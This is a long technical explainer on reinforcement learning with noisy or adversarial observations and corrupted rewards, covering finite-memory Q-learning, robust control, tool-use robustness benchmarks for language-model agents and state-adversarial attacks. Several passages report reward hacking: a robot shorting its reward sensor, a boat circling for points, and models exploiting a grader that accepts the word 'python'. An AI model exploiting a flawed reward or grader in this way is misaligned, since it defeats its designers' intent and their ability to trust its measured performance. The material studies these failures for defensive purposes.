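A car that remembers one turn can solve the junction problem. With noisy sensors, older readings usually hold some information too, so a longer memory is better in principle, but it also takes longer to learn from. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs and Near Optimality* (Kara and Yüksel, 2021) quantifies what an agent gains from each extra step of memory. The agent applies ordinary Q-learning to the last N + 1 observations and the last N actions, treating them as the state.

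They proved that its estimates converge with probability 1 under these conditions:

- There are finitely many observations and actions.
- The learning rate for each combination of window and action is about 1 divided by the number of times the agent has tried it, so that each estimate is a plain average of experience.
- Under the exploration policy, the true state has a single long-run distribution, wherever it starts.
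- The agent tries every action with every possible window infinitely often.

Kara and Yüksel explain why the usual, weaker conditions on learning rates are not enough here. If a hidden state switches between −1 and +1 at every step, an agent that updates its estimates only on odd steps never learns about one of the two values. Its estimates converge, but they misrepresent the task.

Q-learning with a finite window converges to the solution of a slightly different problem. At the start of each window, the agent should have a belief about the state based on everything earlier. The algorithm in effect replaces this belief with the long-run distribution of states during exploration. The resulting policy is near-optimal if this replacement makes little difference by the end of the window.

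This property is known as filter stability. Two observers who start with different beliefs, and then see the same observations and actions, should come to agree. Kara and Yüksel give a test based on overlap. The overlap of two probability distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Let δ_T be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and δ_O the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. For a finite set of states, all of which the agent keeps visiting during exploration, if

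α = (1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_O)

is less than 1, the expected loss compared with the best policy that uses the whole history is at most

4c α^N / (1 − γ)²,

where c is the largest possible cost per step. The bound shrinks exponentially as the window grows.

From either junction, a left turn always takes the car to B and a right turn to A, so the overlap δ_T is 1, α is 0, and a window with one past action is enough.

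One of Kara and Yüksel's examples is a machine that may be working or broken, with an inspection that is wrong 30% of the time. Without repair, a broken machine stays broken with probability 0.9, and a working one breaks with probability 0.4. These two distributions overlap by 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the two with repair also overlap by 0.5. The inspection results overlap by 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so α = 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. With γ = 0.8 and costs of up to 4 per step, the bound on the loss is 400 × 0.7^N. The total cost cannot exceed 20, so the bound is uninformative until N reaches 9. By then there are 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) possible windows, and the agent has to learn a value for each action in each of them.

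Shorter windows may do much better than the bound implies. In two other versions of the machine problem, α was greater than 1, so the test guaranteed nothing, yet the loss fell as the window grew. But the experience needed to learn the values grows exponentially with N, so a designer can't just choose a very long window.

A noisier sensor increases δ_O and lowers α, which makes the guarantee stronger. An agent loses almost nothing by forgetting old readings if they contain almost no information. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) likewise lists sufficiently noisy observations as one source of filter stability, along with states that mix quickly. The guarantee compares the agent with the best policy that has the same noisy readings, and that policy gets worse as the noise increases, so a stronger guarantee doesn't mean that noise improves driving.

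These results use a table with a separate entry for each window, while most agents use neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) studies an intermediate case, in which estimates are weighted sums of fixed features. When the agent only evaluates a fixed policy, its estimates converge if the influence of the past fades quickly enough. Q-learning with such features may not converge even with perfect observations, but Kara found that it does when the features represent the problem exactly, when the agent explores with actions close to the ones it currently prefers, or when the features divide the observations into cells, as a table does.

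*Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (November 2026) extends the finite-memory approach to neural networks. It says earlier work left such an analysis open for agents that learn from ordinary, continuous experience. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) proves that a regularized form of Q-learning converges for agents with any kind of memory, but adds that convergence alone does not make the policy near-optimal. It too relies on filter stability to show near-optimality.

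### Noisy readings and large errors

The size of the noise can also affect how stable learning is. *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) studies a state-noisy MDP, in which the true state s produces a reading s̃ with probability N(s̃ | s), and the policy acts on s̃.

For a fixed policy and a table of values, noise causes no instability. The policy and the noise together behave like a single "merged" policy that acts on the true state:

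π′(a | s) = Σ N(s̃ | s) π(a | s̃), summed over the possible readings s̃.

If a policy always brakes before a bend but the sensor misses 10% of bends, the merged policy brakes before 90% of them. Repeated updates converge to the value of this merged policy because each update is a contraction, which multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at most γ. Sun and colleagues proved this for random noise and for noise that an adversary chooses. They also proved it for algorithms that estimate the probability distribution of the return instead of its average, under a suitable measure of distance between distributions.

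The merged policy's value may still be far below that of the original policy with accurate readings. The table also has an entry for each true state, but an agent with noisy sensors cannot identify the true state. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the failures at the two junctions, where the agent had to attach its estimates to observations while improving its policy.

Sun and colleagues found a further problem with function approximation, which is that the loss can become arbitrarily sensitive to a noisy reading unless something limits the noise. Suppose the critic predicts a return of wx from a single reading x, with w = 2, and the correct return is 10. The prediction is exact at the true reading of 5. A reading of 5.5 gives a prediction of 11, which is off by 1, and a reading of 50 gives a prediction of 100, which is off by 90. The loss is half the squared error, so its sensitivity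 to the reading is the error times w, which is 2 at a reading of 5.5 and 180 at a reading of 50. The uncapped velocity penalty in the experiments of Zhang, Wang and Gao caused a similar problem, but the extreme values came from the reward.

Distributional algorithms can avoid this. C51, for example, divides the possible returns into bins and predicts a probability for each. An extreme reading may lead it to put all the probability in the wrong bins, but no probability can be off by more than 1. Sun and colleagues proved that this bounds the sensitivity of the loss to the reading, however large the noise, as long as the network's weights are bounded. The proof doesn't bound the updates to the weights, though, and in the linear case they still grow with the reading.

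Their experiments compared three algorithms trained on noisy observations. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network and a squared-error-style loss. C51 predicts the probabilities of possible returns, and QRDQN predicts quantiles of the return. The table gives each algorithm's final return with Gaussian noise as a percentage of its final return without noise. CartPole is a pole-balancing task, and Breakout is an Atari game.

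| Algorithm | CartPole, noise 0.05 | CartPole, noise 0.1 | Breakout, noise 0.01 | Breakout, noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 44% | 29% | 59% | about 0% |
| QRDQN | 55% | 43% | 81% | 73% |
| C51 | 67% | 47% | 147% | 89% |

All three algorithms did about equally well without noise, and in each column they had the same reward and equally noisy readings. On CartPole with noise of 0.05, C51 kept 67% of its return, so the readings still contained enough information for a policy that good. DQN kept only 44%, so its loss reflects a failure to learn as well as missing information. Using C51 instead avoided part of that loss without changing the reward.

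The Breakout figures are less certain than the CartPole figures because they average only three runs, compared with 200 for CartPole. Sun and colleagues suggest that C51 improved with slight noise on Breakout because the randomness helped it explore. They also acknowledge that the distributional algorithms' advantage may come partly from learning better internal representations, and not only from bounded gradients.

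### An optimal controller with almost no margin

An agent can converge to the best policy for its reward and observation noise and still be fragile. Control engineers have known this since 1978, when John Doyle published a counterexample. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) turned his counterexample into a reinforcement learning problem.

The machine in the example has a state of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and is unstable: without control, a deviation eventually grows by about 10% every tenth of a second. The controller receives a noisy measurement of x₁ only. Random disturbances, known as process noise, also push the machine around. The reward at each step is

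r = −1000(x₁ + x₂)² − u²,

where u is the controller's command. Because the machine is linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, engineers can calculate the optimal controller exactly. It estimates the state from past measurements and responds in proportion to the estimate.

This controller has almost no room for error. Its gain margin, the range of factors by which the motor's strength can change before the system becomes unstable, is 0.9802 to 1.0007. A motor just 0.1% stronger than expected is therefore enough to make the system unstable. A controller that measures the full state exactly has provably good margins under the same kind of reward, so the fragility comes from having to estimate the state.

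A stronger motor is a change in dynamics, but in a linear system with one sensor and one motor, a sensor that reads 0.1% too high has the same effect on stability as a motor that is 0.1% too strong. The controller is optimal for random sensor errors that average out to zero, but a constant calibration error this small can make the system unstable.

Venkataraman and Seiler then searched for a policy with four adjustable numbers and a memory for past measurements. They started from 30,000 random settings and improved each with 100 gradient steps. To save time, they calculated the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs. The best policy's expected reward was 8.3% worse than the optimum, and its gain margin was 0.9633 to 1.0109. It was slightly less fragile than the optimal controller, but a better search would have brought it closer to that controller and its smaller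 margin.

Adding more process noise in training to get a more robust policy makes the problem worse, because the margins of the optimal controller shrink as this noise grows. Process noise acts like gusts of wind, which push a machine from outside whatever the controller does. An error in motor strength instead changes the effect of every command, so it feeds back through the controller's own actions, and training with gusts does not prepare a controller for that.

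Raising the state weight above 1,000 to penalize deviations more heavily also shrinks the margins. Lowering the weight improves the margins but weakens the response to disturbances. Harsher penalties for deviations can therefore produce a less robust policy, and Venkataraman and Seiler warn that adjusting the reward for robustness can be difficult or counterintuitive in more complex problems.

They kept the reward and instead changed the training, multiplying the controller's commands by 1 + δ, with δ drawn at random between −b and b. The policy now had to work with motors that were too strong or too weak. They tried values of b from 0.1 to 0.4, with 20 searches for each. As b increased, the margins grew, but performance on the original machine got worse. A simplified model of a flexible aircraft gave the same pattern. The designer still has to choose b, but b has a direct physical meaning,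 which a weight in the reward often lacks.

### Training with the errors the agent will meet

Training on noisy observations follows the same principle, and it helped in the HalfCheetah experiments of Gu and colleagues. But in the example of the fast and slow cars, an agent that always trains in noise learns to drive slowly, so it earns 600 instead of 1,000 on a day with accurate readings.

Mixing conditions does not always solve the problem. Suppose that half of the trips have noisy readings and the car can't tell which. Driving fast then has an average value of 668 and driving slowly 573, so the speed reward favours driving fast on every trip, even though this carries a 2% crash risk per step on the noisy ones. Driving slowly becomes the better choice only if about two-thirds of the trips are noisy. Under the same reward, a car that can tell how noisy its readings are, for example by remembering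 how much they jump around, can choose the right speed for each trip and average 773.

Language-model agents provide a recent test outside robotics. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested 21 models on tasks that require calling a software tool with the right name and settings. They started with 199 clean tasks and altered them in 22 ways, in four groups:

- Observation perturbations add typos to the request, or reword the request or the descriptions of the tools.
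- Action perturbations add distracting tools, for example one with the same name as the correct tool.
- Reward perturbations add misleading names or descriptions, such as a "Budget" label on a tool that costs more.
- Transition perturbations make the first call fail, for example with a time-out, so that the agent has to try again.

Observation perturbations lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points in every model. Reward perturbations lowered it by roughly 40 points on average and transition perturbations by roughly 30. Larger models were more accurate on clean tasks but not reliably more robust.

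The language models handled harmless noise well and misleading information badly, so these results don't show that they can cope with wrong observations in general. The typos and rewordings were meant to leave the meaning of a task intact, while the labels in the "reward" group point towards the wrong tool. These labels are also perturbed observations in the usual sense, because they change text that the agent reads, not the reward that trains it.

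Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training could help. They took an existing method that rewards a model for choosing the correct tool and settings, and kept its code and reward unchanged. They replaced about 4,000 clean training tasks with tasks that had observation, action or reward perturbations. They left out transition perturbations to see whether any benefit would carry over to them. The models trained on clean and perturbed tasks both started from the same small model, with 3 billion parameters.

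| Result, in percentage points | Trained on clean tasks | Trained on perturbed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean tasks | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Accuracy on all perturbed tasks | 40.4 | 46.3 |
| Loss from observation perturbations | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Loss from action perturbations | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Loss from reward perturbations | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Loss from transition perturbations | 31.5 | 23.1 |

The model became more robust without becoming less accurate on clean tasks, unlike Venkataraman and Seiler's controllers, which lost some performance. One possible reason is that the perturbation usually doesn't change the right answer to a tool task, whereas a car should drive differently in fog.

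Only the gains on reward and transition perturbations were statistically significant. Observation perturbations had done little harm to begin with, and training with distracting tools did not help the model deal with them. The gain on failed calls is surprising, since the model's training included none. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to persistence. The model trained on clean tasks failed 808 of these tests and made no second call in 47% of the failures. The model trained with distracting tools failed 702 and made no second call in 34% of them, though many of its new attempts were wrong.

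Another experiment measured how much training on one kind of perturbation helps with another. After training on clean tasks, the model solved 18.8% of the tasks with reward perturbations. Training on observation and action perturbations raised this to 23.0%. Adding reward perturbations to the training set, while keeping its size the same, raised it to 30.3%. Some robustness carried over, but most of the gain required training on the same kind of misleading information as in the test.

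## When the reward is computed from the noisy readings

A simulator has the car's true speed, so it can compute the correct reward even when the policy receives noisy readings. A car that learns on a real road usually has only its sensors, so a speedometer error can corrupt both the observation and the reward. How much the error changes the reward depends on the reward formula.

### How the formula changes the error

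Suppose the speedometer reads v + e, where v is the true speed and e is a Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The table gives the average reward under five formulas.

| Reward formula, applied to the reading | Average reward at true speed v |
|---|---|
| Speed | v |
| Absolute speed | about 0.8σ when parked, close to v above 2σ |
| −(speed − v*)², for a target speed v* | −(v − v*)² − σ² |
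| Speed, capped at 4 | 4 − 0.4σ when v = 4 |
| 1 if speed is at least 10, otherwise 0 | probability that the reading is at least 10 |

The reward for speed is correct on average at every speed, even if σ changes with speed. In general, only a linear formula has this property. Where a formula curves upwards, positive errors add more than negative errors take away, so the agent receives too much reward on average, and where it curves downwards, too little.

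A designer might reward absolute speed so that driving in either direction counts. A parked car then earns about 0.8σ per step, because errors of both signs count as movement. With σ = 1 metre per second and γ = 0.99, an agent early in training that drives at 2 metres per second and has a 2% chance of crashing at each step has a true return of 2 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or 67, and a measured return of 68. A parked car has a true return of 0 but a measured return of 80, so the agent can raise its measured return by staying parked. A penalty for distance from the lane centre has the same problem, since distance is also an absolute value.

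The squared formula rewards the car for holding a target speed. If σ is the same at all speeds, noise lowers the reward by the same amount everywhere and the best speed is still v*. But if the error grows with speed, so that σ = kv, the average reward is −(v − v*)² − k²v². This is highest at

v = v* / (1 + k²),

which is 9.17 instead of 10 when k = 0.3. The car learns to drive a little too slowly because its readings are steadier there.

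Even a constant reduction in reward matters if a crash ends the episode. Suppose the reward is 5 − (v − v*)² and σ = 3. A car that holds the target speed perfectly should earn 5 per step, but it averages −4, for a return of −400 over 100 steps, so it would score higher by crashing immediately.

Errors in the threshold bonus occur mainly near the threshold. With σ = 0.5, a car at 9.5 metres per second collects the bonus 16% of the time, and a car at 10.5 misses it 16% of the time. To collect it on 98% of steps, the car has to drive at 11 metres per second.

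When the reward is computed from noisy readings, simplicity helps only if it means linearity. A reward with ten terms stays correct on average if every term is linear in the readings and the errors average out to zero. Absolute speed is as simple a reward as speed, but noise biases it because absolute value is not linear.

A reward that is right on average can still be very imprecise at each step. A car at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second. If the code subtracts two position readings, each with an independent error of 1 metre, the measured progress in that step has an error of about 1.4 metres. Without discounting, all but the first and last errors cancel over an episode, as potentials do in reward shaping, so the total after 100 steps is still off by about 1.4 metres. If progress were instead measured with a speedometer, with independent errors of 1.4 metres per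 step, the total would be off by about 14 metres.

### Correcting random errors

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* offers a way to remove the bias when the reward has a finite number of levels. A confusion matrix C gives the probability that each true level appears as each observed level, and these probabilities do not depend on the state. With two levels, r₊ and r₋, let e₊ be the chance that the high reward appears as the low one, and e₋ the chance of the opposite error. The agent then replaces each observed reward with a surrogate:

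- if it observes r₊: [(1 − e₋)r₊ − e₊r₋] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)
- if it observes r₋: [(1 − e₊)r₋ − e₋r₊] / (1 − e₊ − e₋).

For example, let the levels be 1 and 0, with e₊ = 0.2 and e₋ = 0.1. The surrogates are 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.286 and −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.143. When the true reward is 1, the agent receives 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 on average. When the true reward is 0, the average is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. With more levels, the surrogates are C⁻¹R, where R lists the true levels. For a continuous reward, the method first divides the range into intervals.

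The correction is not always necessary. When the true reward r is either 1 or 0, the average observed reward is e₋ + (1 − e₊ − e₋)r, which is linear in r. If the factor 1 − e₊ − e₋ is positive, the ranking of policies stays the same in a task that never ends, but the added constant e₋ can change the ranking in a task that can end.

In CartPole, the agent should earn 1 for every step that it keeps the pole up, but some rewards flip to −1. With 30% of rewards flipped, the average reward per step is still positive, at 0.4. With 70% flipped, it is −0.4, so dropping the pole quickly gives the best return. In the experiments, where the highest possible score was 200, Q-learning scored 135 without the correction and 149 with it at the 30% rate. At the 70% rate, it scored 57 without the correction and 178 with it.

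Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges with probability 1 to the optimal values if the MDP is finite, the confusion matrix is known and invertible, and the learning rates meet the usual conditions. However, the surrogates have higher variance than the observed rewards. In the example, the two surrogates are 1.43 apart, while the true levels are 1 apart. If both error rates were 45%, the surrogates would be 10 apart. The bound on the experience needed grows as 1 / (1 − e₊ − e₋)², so noise roughly doubles it in the example and multiplies it by 100 when both error rates are 45%. When the error rates add up to 1, the observed reward contains no information about the true reward, and the surrogate formula divides by zero.

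Designers rarely know the confusion matrix, so the agent may have to estimate it. To do so, the agent collects repeated rewards for each state and action, takes the most common one as true and counts the rest as errors. This assumes that the true reward never varies for a given state and action, and that the agent recognizes a state when it returns to it, which it may not if its observations come from the same faulty sensor as its rewards. On five Atari games at a noise rate of 0.3, correcting the rewards with the estimated matrix raised PPO's average score by 81%, but the Seaquest score fell from 409 to 262.

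The factor 1 − e₊ − e₋ also appears in the training of language models, where a program or another model marks each answer right or wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in this marking and found that random errors mostly slow learning. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, a model that began at 5% on a set of maths problems reached 76% with correct rewards and 72% when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were flipped. Tolerance varied, however, and another model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

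Errors that a model can learn to trigger did far more harm. When Egashira and colleagues trained models with a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 86% to under 1%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than how often it occurs.

### Errors that the agent can seek out

The same distinction applies to a car's sensors. A speedometer that always reads 10% too high multiplies every speed reward by 1.1, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. But a sensor that measures wheel rotation reads too high when the wheels slip, so a car rewarded on its readings may learn to spin its wheels. If an attacker shifts the reported position forward by 1 metre per step, a parked car receives the same reward as one travelling at 10 metres per second. In the last two cases the reward is still linear in the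 reading, but linearity doesn't help because the errors no longer average to zero.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models such errors with a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into an observed one. In one of its examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In another, a real case, an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race.

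They proved that without assumptions about the corruption, no agent can do reliably well. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any environment then has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, with a corruption function that makes the observed rewards identical. An agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. If the robot observes a lower reward for baking cakes than for standing in the shower, it can't tell which reading is false.

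An agent can still do badly when only a few states have corrupt rewards. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments with at most two corrupt states and many ways to earn a high reward, where the agent could go to any state and stay there. An agent that maximized the observed reward could still lose nearly all the true reward available, and so could one that treated the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. This happens because an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation can contradict a false reading.

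One remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from readings taken in other states. If at most q states corrupt their own readings, the agent can learn a state's true reward from a reading taken in a state known to be safe, or by majority vote among readings from more than 2q different states. Timing gates beside a race track would serve a similar purpose, because wheelspin does not affect them.

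When no second source exists, the agent can optimize less aggressively. In the simplest version of quantilization, it explores every state, picks one at random from those with a high observed reward, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the average loss is at most about 0.06 per step. But this guarantee assumes that high rewards are common and that the agent can collect them by staying put, which a racing car cannot do. Everitt and colleagues also define a version for other tasks but consider it impractical to run.

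### Rewards for detected events

Reward machines can pay for a sequence of events, such as picking up a parcel and then delivering it, but they need detectors to report the events. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an agent that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. Only 2 of the 108 cells in its grid contain coffee. The coffee sensor is correct 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present. When it fires, the probability that coffee is really there is only

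(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) = 0.65.

The event is so rare that false alarms make up about a third of all detections. A bonus for each detection would therefore often go to an agent that had found nothing.

Parac and colleagues instead track a probability for each state of the reward machine. The agent is rewarded when the probability that it has completed the task rises, and penalized when the probability that it has failed rises. Their system also learns the reward machine from noisy detections, although it is told correctly whether each episode succeeded or failed.

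They tested the new system on three office tasks with a noisy sensor for the first required event, or for both coffee and mail in the task that involved both. When 10% of the detections were wrong, the system solved all three. An earlier method that treated every detection as true did well without noise but much worse with it. When 20% of the detections were wrong, the new system also struggled on the hardest task, visiting four places in order. In a separate test at that noise level, agents did well with sequences of up to three places, less well with four and badly with five. Detection errors are more likely over a longer sequence, so the system has fewer correct examples to learn from.

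Repeated readings also inflate the agent's confidence, because the calculation treats them as independent although they all concern the same cell. If the agent stays where the coffee sensor has fired and gets the same reading twice more, its estimated probability of having coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. Parac and colleagues saw little effect from this in their experiments.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger effect. In one of its experiments, a mining robot cannot reliably distinguish gold from worthless pyrite. If the robot thinks a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold, digging there k times raises its estimated probability of having found gold to 1 − 0.7ᵏ, or 66% after three digs. The probability should stay at 30%, because digging again doesn't change whether the cell contains gold. Agents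 that received this estimate as part of their observation dug repeatedly in the same place, even though their rewards in training were correct. A reward based on the estimate would have reinforced this behavior.

Li and colleagues largely solved the problem by predicting the machine's state from the whole history, so that repeated readings of one cell count only once. In their more complex tasks, a neural network learned to do this, and agents that used it performed almost as well as agents that knew the true events. But a designer with only faulty sensors doesn't have the correctly labelled histories needed to train the network.

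### Training for the worst plausible reward

A designer who cannot correct the reward can list the rewards that might be the true one and train for the worst of them. This is called reward-robust learning. If U is the set of plausible rewards and J(π, r) is the return of policy π under reward r, the aim is

max over π of min over r in U of J(π, r).

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many rewards in a set of plausible rewards differ only by potential-based shaping, and so rank all policies identically. In their smallest example, two actions lead from one state to the same next state, and each has an unknown reward between 0 and 1, so the set is a square. Adding the same amount to both rewards is a form of shaping, so only the difference between them affects the choice of action. That difference,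 a number between −1 and 1, can therefore replace the square.

Liu and colleagues proved that removing the shaping directions does not change any policy's worst-case return, provided the potential is zero at the start. Removing them helps the search for the worst reward, because the search algorithm uses noisy estimates and can otherwise move in directions that don't affect the return. On a small grid, a substantial share of the standard method's updates went in these directions, and it ended with a lower worst-case return than the method that removed them.

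In larger tasks, their method avoids the search. For two common types of set, maximizing the worst-case return is equivalent to maximizing the ordinary return plus a term that keeps the policy random or close to a reference policy. A small network learns which part of the given reward is shaping, the code subtracts that part, and PPO trains on the rest. Across eight simulated tasks, adding the subtraction to the same robust training raised returns under the original reward by 9% to 38% with one type of set and by 12% to 108% with the other. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the gains come from easier learning.

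Protection against wrong rewards was more limited. Liu and colleagues trained Walker2d with random reward shifts that could make walking backwards rewarding, then scored it with the original reward. With unshifted rewards, the average return was 3,386 with their method and 2,862 without it. At a large shift, the returns were −188 and −260. Adding the subtracted part back in stages lowered the return each time, which supports their explanation, but neither policy had learned to walk forward well. These tests changed the reward directly rather than simulating a faulty sensor.

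However, some sensor errors act like shaping. Suppose a position sensor is off by an amount b(s) that depends only on where the car is. A reward for measured progress then includes an extra b(s′) − b(s), which is potential-based shaping except for a remainder of (1 − γ)b(s′). With γ = 0.99 and errors of up to 3 metres, the remainder is at most 3 centimetres per step, so driving in circles in the faulty area earns almost no extra reward. If the reward instead uses a speedometer that reads too high in that area, the car gets extra reward on every pass and may learn to circle there, like the boat in the lagoon.

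## Adversarial perturbations of what the agent sees

In this setting, the reward is correct at every step and only the policy's readings are false. Random errors partly cancel out over time, but an adversary can choose errors that all push the car the same way, or wait for a moment when one wrong action would cause a crash.

### The state-adversarial decision process

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues modelled perturbed observations by adding an adversary ν to an ordinary MDP. At each step the adversary replaces the true state s with a false reading ν(s), chosen from a set B(s) of permitted readings. For a car's GPS sensor, B(s) might contain every position within two metres of the true one. The policy chooses its action from the false reading, with probabilities π(a | ν(s)), but the car moves and earns reward from its true position. The adversary cannot directly move the car or change the reward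 function.

For a fixed policy, the worst case can be computed step by step. Start with any estimate of each state's value. Then, for each state, try every permitted reading ŝ, work out what would follow from the policy's actions at ŝ, and keep the lowest result:

V(s) ← min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Like ordinary policy evaluation, this update is a contraction, so the estimates converge to the policy's value under the strongest possible adversary. The adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP in which the actions are false readings and the reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Since every finite MDP has an optimal deterministic policy, the adversary gains nothing by acting at random.

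Choosing the policy is harder, because the strongest adversary depends on the policy. Zhang and colleagues showed with a small example that there may be no best policy.

### Three states and no best policy

The agent can stay in its current state or move on, from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. It earns a reward of 1 for moving on from state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show the agent any state in place of any other.

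With accurate readings, the agent should move on from state 1 and then stay, for a return of 100. The adversary can completely defeat this policy by showing state 1 as state 2, so the agent stays where it should move, and states 2 and 3 as state 1, so the agent moves where it should stay. The same attack works on every deterministic policy that stays in one state and moves on in another. The table gives returns under the strongest adversary. Zhang and colleagues calculated the first four rows, and the last follows from the same equations.

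| Policy | Starting in state 1 | In state 2 | In state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The adversary cannot affect the last four policies because they ignore the agent's observations. As in the example of the two junctions that look alike, every deterministic memoryless policy does worse than the coin flip in at least one state.

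No memoryless policy, deterministic or randomized, is best from every state here. A best policy would have to do as well as "always stay" from states 2 and 3, which requires never leaving them, and also earn something from state 1, which requires sometimes moving on when it sees state 1. But then the adversary can make it leave state 2 or 3 by showing it state 1 there. Staying with probability 0.99 gives 42.8, 85.1 and 71.1 for the three states, which is better than staying with probability 0.9 in two states and worse in the other.

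If the designer fixes where episodes start, each policy has a single worst-case return, and a finite problem like this one again has a best policy. Memory helps even more because the moves are deterministic. An agent that knows where it started and remembers its moves can work out where it is, ignore the readings and earn 100.

### How much an attack can cost

Although a best policy may not exist, Zhang and colleagues could limit how much any given policy loses. The limit depends on how far a false reading can change the policy's action probabilities. They measured this by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. If a car brakes with probability 0.90 on the true reading and 0.85 on the false one, and otherwise coasts, the distance is 0.05. Let D be the largest such distance over all states and permitted readings.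 Then the loss of value in any state is at most

αD, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] max|R|.

With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward. If rewards are never negative, the return is at most 100 times the largest reward, so no attack can reduce it by more than that. The bound is informative only if D is below 100 / 19,802, or about 0.5%. For a Gaussian policy with a one-dimensional action, this means the average action could shift by only about 1.3% of its standard deviation. Rescaling the reward doesn't help, since it multiplies α and the return by the same factor.

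The bound is loose, but a small D can still cause a large loss. Suppose every step earns 1 and a single wrong action ends the episode. A policy that makes no mistakes has a return of 100. If false readings make it choose wrongly on 1% of steps, its return falls to 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. The bound allows a loss of 198, about four times the actual loss. In a task where mistakes are easy to correct, the same 1% error rate would reduce the return far less, but α would be the same because it depends only on γ and the largest reward.

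Adding a large penalty weakens the guarantee. For the car that earns 2 per step, a crash penalty of 100 multiplies max|R|, and so α, by 50, while the largest loss an attack could cause rises only from 200 to 300. D therefore now has to be below about 0.015%. This weakness is in the bound and doesn't show that a crash penalty makes a policy more fragile.

### Penalizing changes in the action

The bound was more useful as a guide to training. If false readings barely change the policy's actions, they can't do much harm, so Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for such changes to PPO's training objective. For a walking robot, the policy network outputs an average action μ(s), and the actual action varies around it with a fixed covariance Σ. At each visited state the penalty is

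(κ/2) · max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

This is the largest squared change in the average action that a permitted perturbation of the observation could cause, relative to the policy's randomness. The weight κ sets how much this change counts, and the reward stays the same.

The search for the maximum would naturally start at the true reading, but the gradient there is zero, so one version of the method adds random noise to the search. Another uses convex relaxation to calculate an upper limit on how far the network's output can move, and penalizes that limit.

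The table gives each policy's natural return, followed by its lowest average return under five kinds of attack. The budget ε was 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other two, applied after rescaling the readings to a common range. The middle rows show an older defence that attacks the agent during training. The last row uses the noisy search.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
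| Standard PPO | 3,168 / 733 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Attacks on half of the steps | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| Attacks on every step | 6 / 4 | −113 / −115 | 141 / 113 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

The reward is the same within each column, but the return under attack is two to seven times as high with the smoothness penalty as with standard PPO. So these rewards alone neither made the policies fragile nor protected them. PPO results vary a lot between runs, but when Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents with each method, most of those trained with the penalty still did better under attack.

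The Humanoid result is weaker evidence about speed rewards than the Hopper and Walker2d results. In the standard version of Humanoid, each step without a fall earns 5 points and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so staying upright throughout earns about 5,000. Most of the 6,074 points earned under attack therefore come from not falling. Hopper and Walker2d give 1 point per step for staying up and 1 for each metre per second of speed, so their higher returns come mainly from speed. The protection was weaker on these two tasks, and the regularized Hopper agent still lost 60% of its return.

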